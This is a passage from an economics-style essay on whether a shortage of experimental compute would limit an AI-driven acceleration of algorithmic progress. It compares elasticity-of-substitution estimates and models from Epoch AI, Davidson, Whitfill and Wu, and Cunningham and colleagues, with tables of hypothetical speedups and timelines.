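AI research has seen much larger changes in its input ratio, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one abundant AI labor would cause. Laboratories have had more and more operations per employee, and American R&D has had more and more capital per worker, while abundant AI labor would reduce compute per researcher. As with Jones's simulation, a good fit where compute is abundant does not show that methods exist for research where compute is scarce relative to labor. Near-frontier experiments per employee probably did fall, which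 is the relevant direction, but the data on that ratio are the weakest.

New forecasts still draw on estimates from factories. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that σ is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. It takes the central value and the upper limit from Epoch AI's model of automation, and reports that models of this kind use values from 0.5 to 0.67, based partly on substitution between ordinary capital and labor. Its σ describes how well different research tasks replace one another, and how well the compute that runs AI researchers replaces humans. The paper's model has no experimental compute, so its finding that uncertainty about σ hardly matters does not apply to a shortage of compute for experiments.

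### Measurements that could settle it

Whitfill and Wu have since become more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 survey, which they co-wrote, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. The survey also says it is unclear whether laboratories need more experimental compute as their training runs grow, which is the point on which the two versions of the model differ.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they suggest replacing some human labor with AI labor. The cheapest option is a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

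The answer to the third question serves as a benchmark. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, the gains from doubling each input separately multiply to the gain from doubling both. If each doubling multiplies progress by 1.41, doubling both should multiply it by 2. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, each doubling multiplies progress by only 1.33, so the product is 1.78, while doubling both still multiplies progress by 2. The comparison still works if parallel research is partly wasteful, because the waste reduces the logarithms of all three answers by the same proportion.

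Few managers could reliably tell a 41% gain from a 33% gain. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would make the difference clearer, since progress would multiply by 3.2 in the Cobb-Douglas case and by 1.8 if σ were 0.5. The answers would also depend on whether managers pictured their current projects with more people or a laboratory reorganized around them. An experiment lasting a few weeks would have the same problem, because teams would mostly keep their existing methods. Giving teams a year with the new mix of inputs would come closer to measuring the elasticity in Jones's theorem.

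## What would Cobb-Douglas behavior change about a compute bottleneck?

The elasticity matters most if AI systems multiply a laboratory's cognitive labor much faster than its compute can grow. In that case, it determines how fast research can go on a fixed stock of chips.

### The speed of progress with fixed compute

Suppose compute stays at today's level, both inputs have equal weight, and today's speed of progress is 1. Under a CES function with ρ below 0, speed stays below 0.5^(1/ρ) however much labor is added. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, speed is the square root of labor, measured as a multiple of today's level, so it has no upper limit.

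| Labor | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| × 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| × 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| × 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

The four cases are hard to tell apart with ten times the labor, but with 100,000 times the labor, the Cobb-Douglas laboratory is 57 times as fast as the one with ρ = −0.4.

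Fixed compute still slows the Cobb-Douglas laboratory down. It needs 100 times the labor to go ten times as fast and 10,000 times the labor to go 100 times as fast, whereas ten times as much labor and compute together would make it ten times as fast. With 100 times the labor, doubling its compute still raises its speed from 10 to 14. The same doubling would raise the speed of the laboratory with a ρ of −0.4 from 3.9 to 7.0, because a shortage of compute makes each extra chip more valuable.

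The ceilings also depend heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as the spending shares in the previous section suggest, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at a ρ of −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 at −0.4. A Cobb-Douglas laboratory with θ = 2/3 still has no ceiling, but 100 times the labor makes it only 4.6 times as fast.

### Two readings of the same formula

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, argue that a shortage of compute would end a software-driven acceleration early. In a post that Forethought quotes, they say they know of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other in AI research, but that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. From Oberfield and Raval's elasticity of substitution of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, they conclude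 that the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, reconstructs the argument as a claim that progress could never exceed about six times today's speed. He replies by reasoning backward from the maximum speed to ρ. Economists' estimates of ρ, as he has heard them, run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speeds between about 2 and 100 times today's. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and is doubtful even about one below 30. With unlimited labor, he argues, a laboratory could optimize every part of its software, generate much better ideas, design better experiments and stop the bad ones early, while a washing-machine factory would gain far less from the same effort. He therefore thinks ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

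Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He defines it as an event in which effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He expects compute bottlenecks to have little effect until labor has grown by several orders of magnitude.

Davidson derives his range for ρ from a judgment about the maximum speed, so the range is not independent evidence for that judgment. The range also depends on the equal weights. With a weight of two thirds on compute, a maximum speed above 30 would require a ρ above −0.12. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and he thinks somebody should explore that position.

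### Why the elasticity does not settle the question

The elasticity describes how labor and compute combine at one moment. Whether progress accelerates also depends on how each discovery affects later research. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it may also leave fewer easy improvements to find.

Whitfill and Wu put both effects into one equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

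dA/dt = B · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

B is a constant, F is the CES function, and λ is at most 1 and allows for waste in parallel research. If φ is 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage each year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks as algorithms improve, because ideas get harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. Inference compute is the compute that runs these AI researchers. If each copy needs c units of compute, the laboratory has A · (inference compute)/c copies, so better algorithms increase L even when every stock of compute stays fixed. The condition for explosive growth depends on σ.

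| σ | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Compute caps research effort, so progress can speed up only if ideas get easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − θ)λ > 1 | Research effort grows as A^(1−θ) |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | AI labor can replace compute, so research effort grows in proportion to A |

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant staff of human researchers would then also produce an explosion.

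The other two conditions are easier to compare with data if we define r = λ/(1 − φ), the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth is explosive if r is above 1 when σ is above 1, or above 1/(1 − θ) when σ is exactly 1. The Cobb-Douglas threshold is 2 if θ is 1/2 and 3 if θ is 2/3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of r, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, although some of the ranges reach above 3. So a laboratory could meet every condition of Jones's theorem and still see its progress slow down.

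Davidson is more optimistic and thinks returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is 0. Part of the difference may be that Whitfill and Wu's equation counts only the number of AI researchers, while each generation of AI is also more capable than the last. If every doubling of A doubled both the number of copies and the usefulness of each copy, it would quadruple L, and the threshold at θ = 1/2 would fall from 2 to 1.

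### How long an acceleration lasts

When σ is below 1, progress can still accelerate for a time. With equal weights, a 1% increase in labor at first raises research effort by 0.5%, and this response shrinks as labor becomes abundant. Progress accelerates as long as r times the response is above 1. If r is 3, the acceleration ends when the response falls to one third. By then, labor has grown 5.7-fold if ρ is −0.4, 32-fold if ρ is −0.2, and 1,024-fold if ρ is −0.1.

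AI labor grows in step with A in this model, so at a ρ of −0.4 the acceleration ends before efficiency has improved tenfold. That matches the claim by Epoch's researchers, which Davidson could not trace. Their conclusion depends on r. The acceleration would last through a 16-fold improvement if r were 4 and would never start if r were 2.

A large influx of AI researchers uses up this room at once. With 100 times today's labor and a ρ of −0.4, the response falls to 0.14, and r would have to exceed 7 for progress to accelerate further. The laboratory would speed up once and then slow down.

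Even a true explosion can be slow. The next table shows how long a laboratory would take to make its algorithms 100,000 times as efficient, the gain in Davidson's definition. The calculation uses Whitfill and Wu's equation with fixed compute, equal weights and λ = 0.6. It assumes efficiency triples each year at today's level of effort and AI labor starts at 100 times today's labor.

| σ | r = 1.2 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
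|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 205 years | 33 years | 15 years |
| 0.83 | 87 years | 15 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.91 | 35 years | 6.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 11 months | 5 months | 4 months |

The wait is about 10 to 20 times shorter with a Cobb-Douglas function than with a σ of 0.71. None of the laboratories with a σ of 1 or less meets Davidson's one-year limit, though a faster start or more capable AI researchers could change that. Estimates of today's pace go up to tenfold a year when they include improvements outside pretraining, and at that pace every wait in the table would be about half as long. The table also assumes that r stays constant over five orders of magnitude, which is optimistic for algorithms already close to their physical limit.

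### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Whitfill and Wu's table treats research compute as a fixed number of operations. Davidson objects that laboratories need experiments rather than operations. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow with A, and because F has constant returns to scale, research effort grows in proportion to A whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 in every row of the table. A laboratory with a σ of 0.71 and an r of 1.2 would need 2.7 years rather than 205 years.

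Sceptics answer that useful experiments have to keep pace with the most capable models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by researchers at the University of Chicago, finds that the biggest past advances relied on large amounts of compute and concludes that a software-only explosion is harder to achieve. If only near-frontier experiments count, better algorithms do not increase the number of useful experiments, and the original conditions apply again. Whether better algorithms let researchers learn what they need with less compute can therefore matter more for a forecast than whether σ is 0.7 or 1.

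### Models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They measure the strength of the feedback at a given moment by multiplying three responses:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%;
- how much research effort grows when AI capabilities improve;
- how much capabilities improve when algorithms become more efficient.

Progress accelerates without any growth in compute or human labor if the product of the three responses is above 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They set the first response at 1 and the third at 6.5, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15% for the product to exceed 1.

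Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The product of the three responses is then about 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. In their note for METR, two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

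Experimental compute enters this calculation through the second response. If labor and experiments are complements, a given improvement in AI adds less and less to research effort as experiments become the scarce input. A measurement taken today already reflects σ, but forecasting how fast the response will fall requires knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that an acceleration at one point in time might be only a growth spurt.

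Their formulas treat a one-point gain on the index as equivalent to having more AI researchers, and estimates from 2023 put the exponent for this exchange between 0.15 and 0.3. For a laboratory that minimizes its costs, the second response is this exponent multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If experiments keep two thirds of spending, as a Cobb-Douglas function with θ = 2/3 would imply, that share is at most one third. The response is then at most 0.10, below the required 0.15 even if AI has replaced every human researcher. The exponent is out of date and combines two separate studies, so this only roughly indicates that a Cobb-Douglas laboratory could still depend too much on compute to accelerate through software alone.

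*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does assume a σ, of 0.61 between research tasks, some of which only humans can do. Those tasks cap research output, however many AI researchers work on the rest. The cap still rises as AI takes over more tasks. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do and L is here the number of human researchers, the most research they can support is

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

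At a σ of 0.61, halving the human-only share raises the cap about sixfold. An explosion therefore requires AI both to take over the remaining tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough.

The paper expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1. Its central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for running costs, so running costs are the tighter constraint. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulated draws, but the paper stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The assumed σ affects only the return on taking over tasks, which would be about 1.35 even if σ were 0. If experimental compute counts as a research input, total inputs have grown by 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86, and the return on running costs falls from 1.07 to 0.80.

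The rising cap suggests how a laboratory with a σ below 1 could overcome a shortage of experimental compute. Its cap would also rise if researchers kept finding ways to do without experiments in more and more of their work. Similarly, in Jones's model, a growing stock of methods moves the limit on abundant labor outward. But we can't infer how quickly research could do without experiments from how quickly AI takes over human tasks.

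In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that compute is fixed. In their model, higher output pays for more research, and advances in one research sector help the others. A simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere reaches a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

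Compute growth also matters more for a laboratory with abundant labor if σ is below 1, because the laboratory is then near its ceiling, and the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If its labor stopped growing while its research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with global AI computing capacity, its research effort would grow almost as fast, compared with 1.8-fold a year under a Cobb-Douglas function with θ = 1/2. The rigid laboratory would gain more from each new chip but start from a much lower speed.
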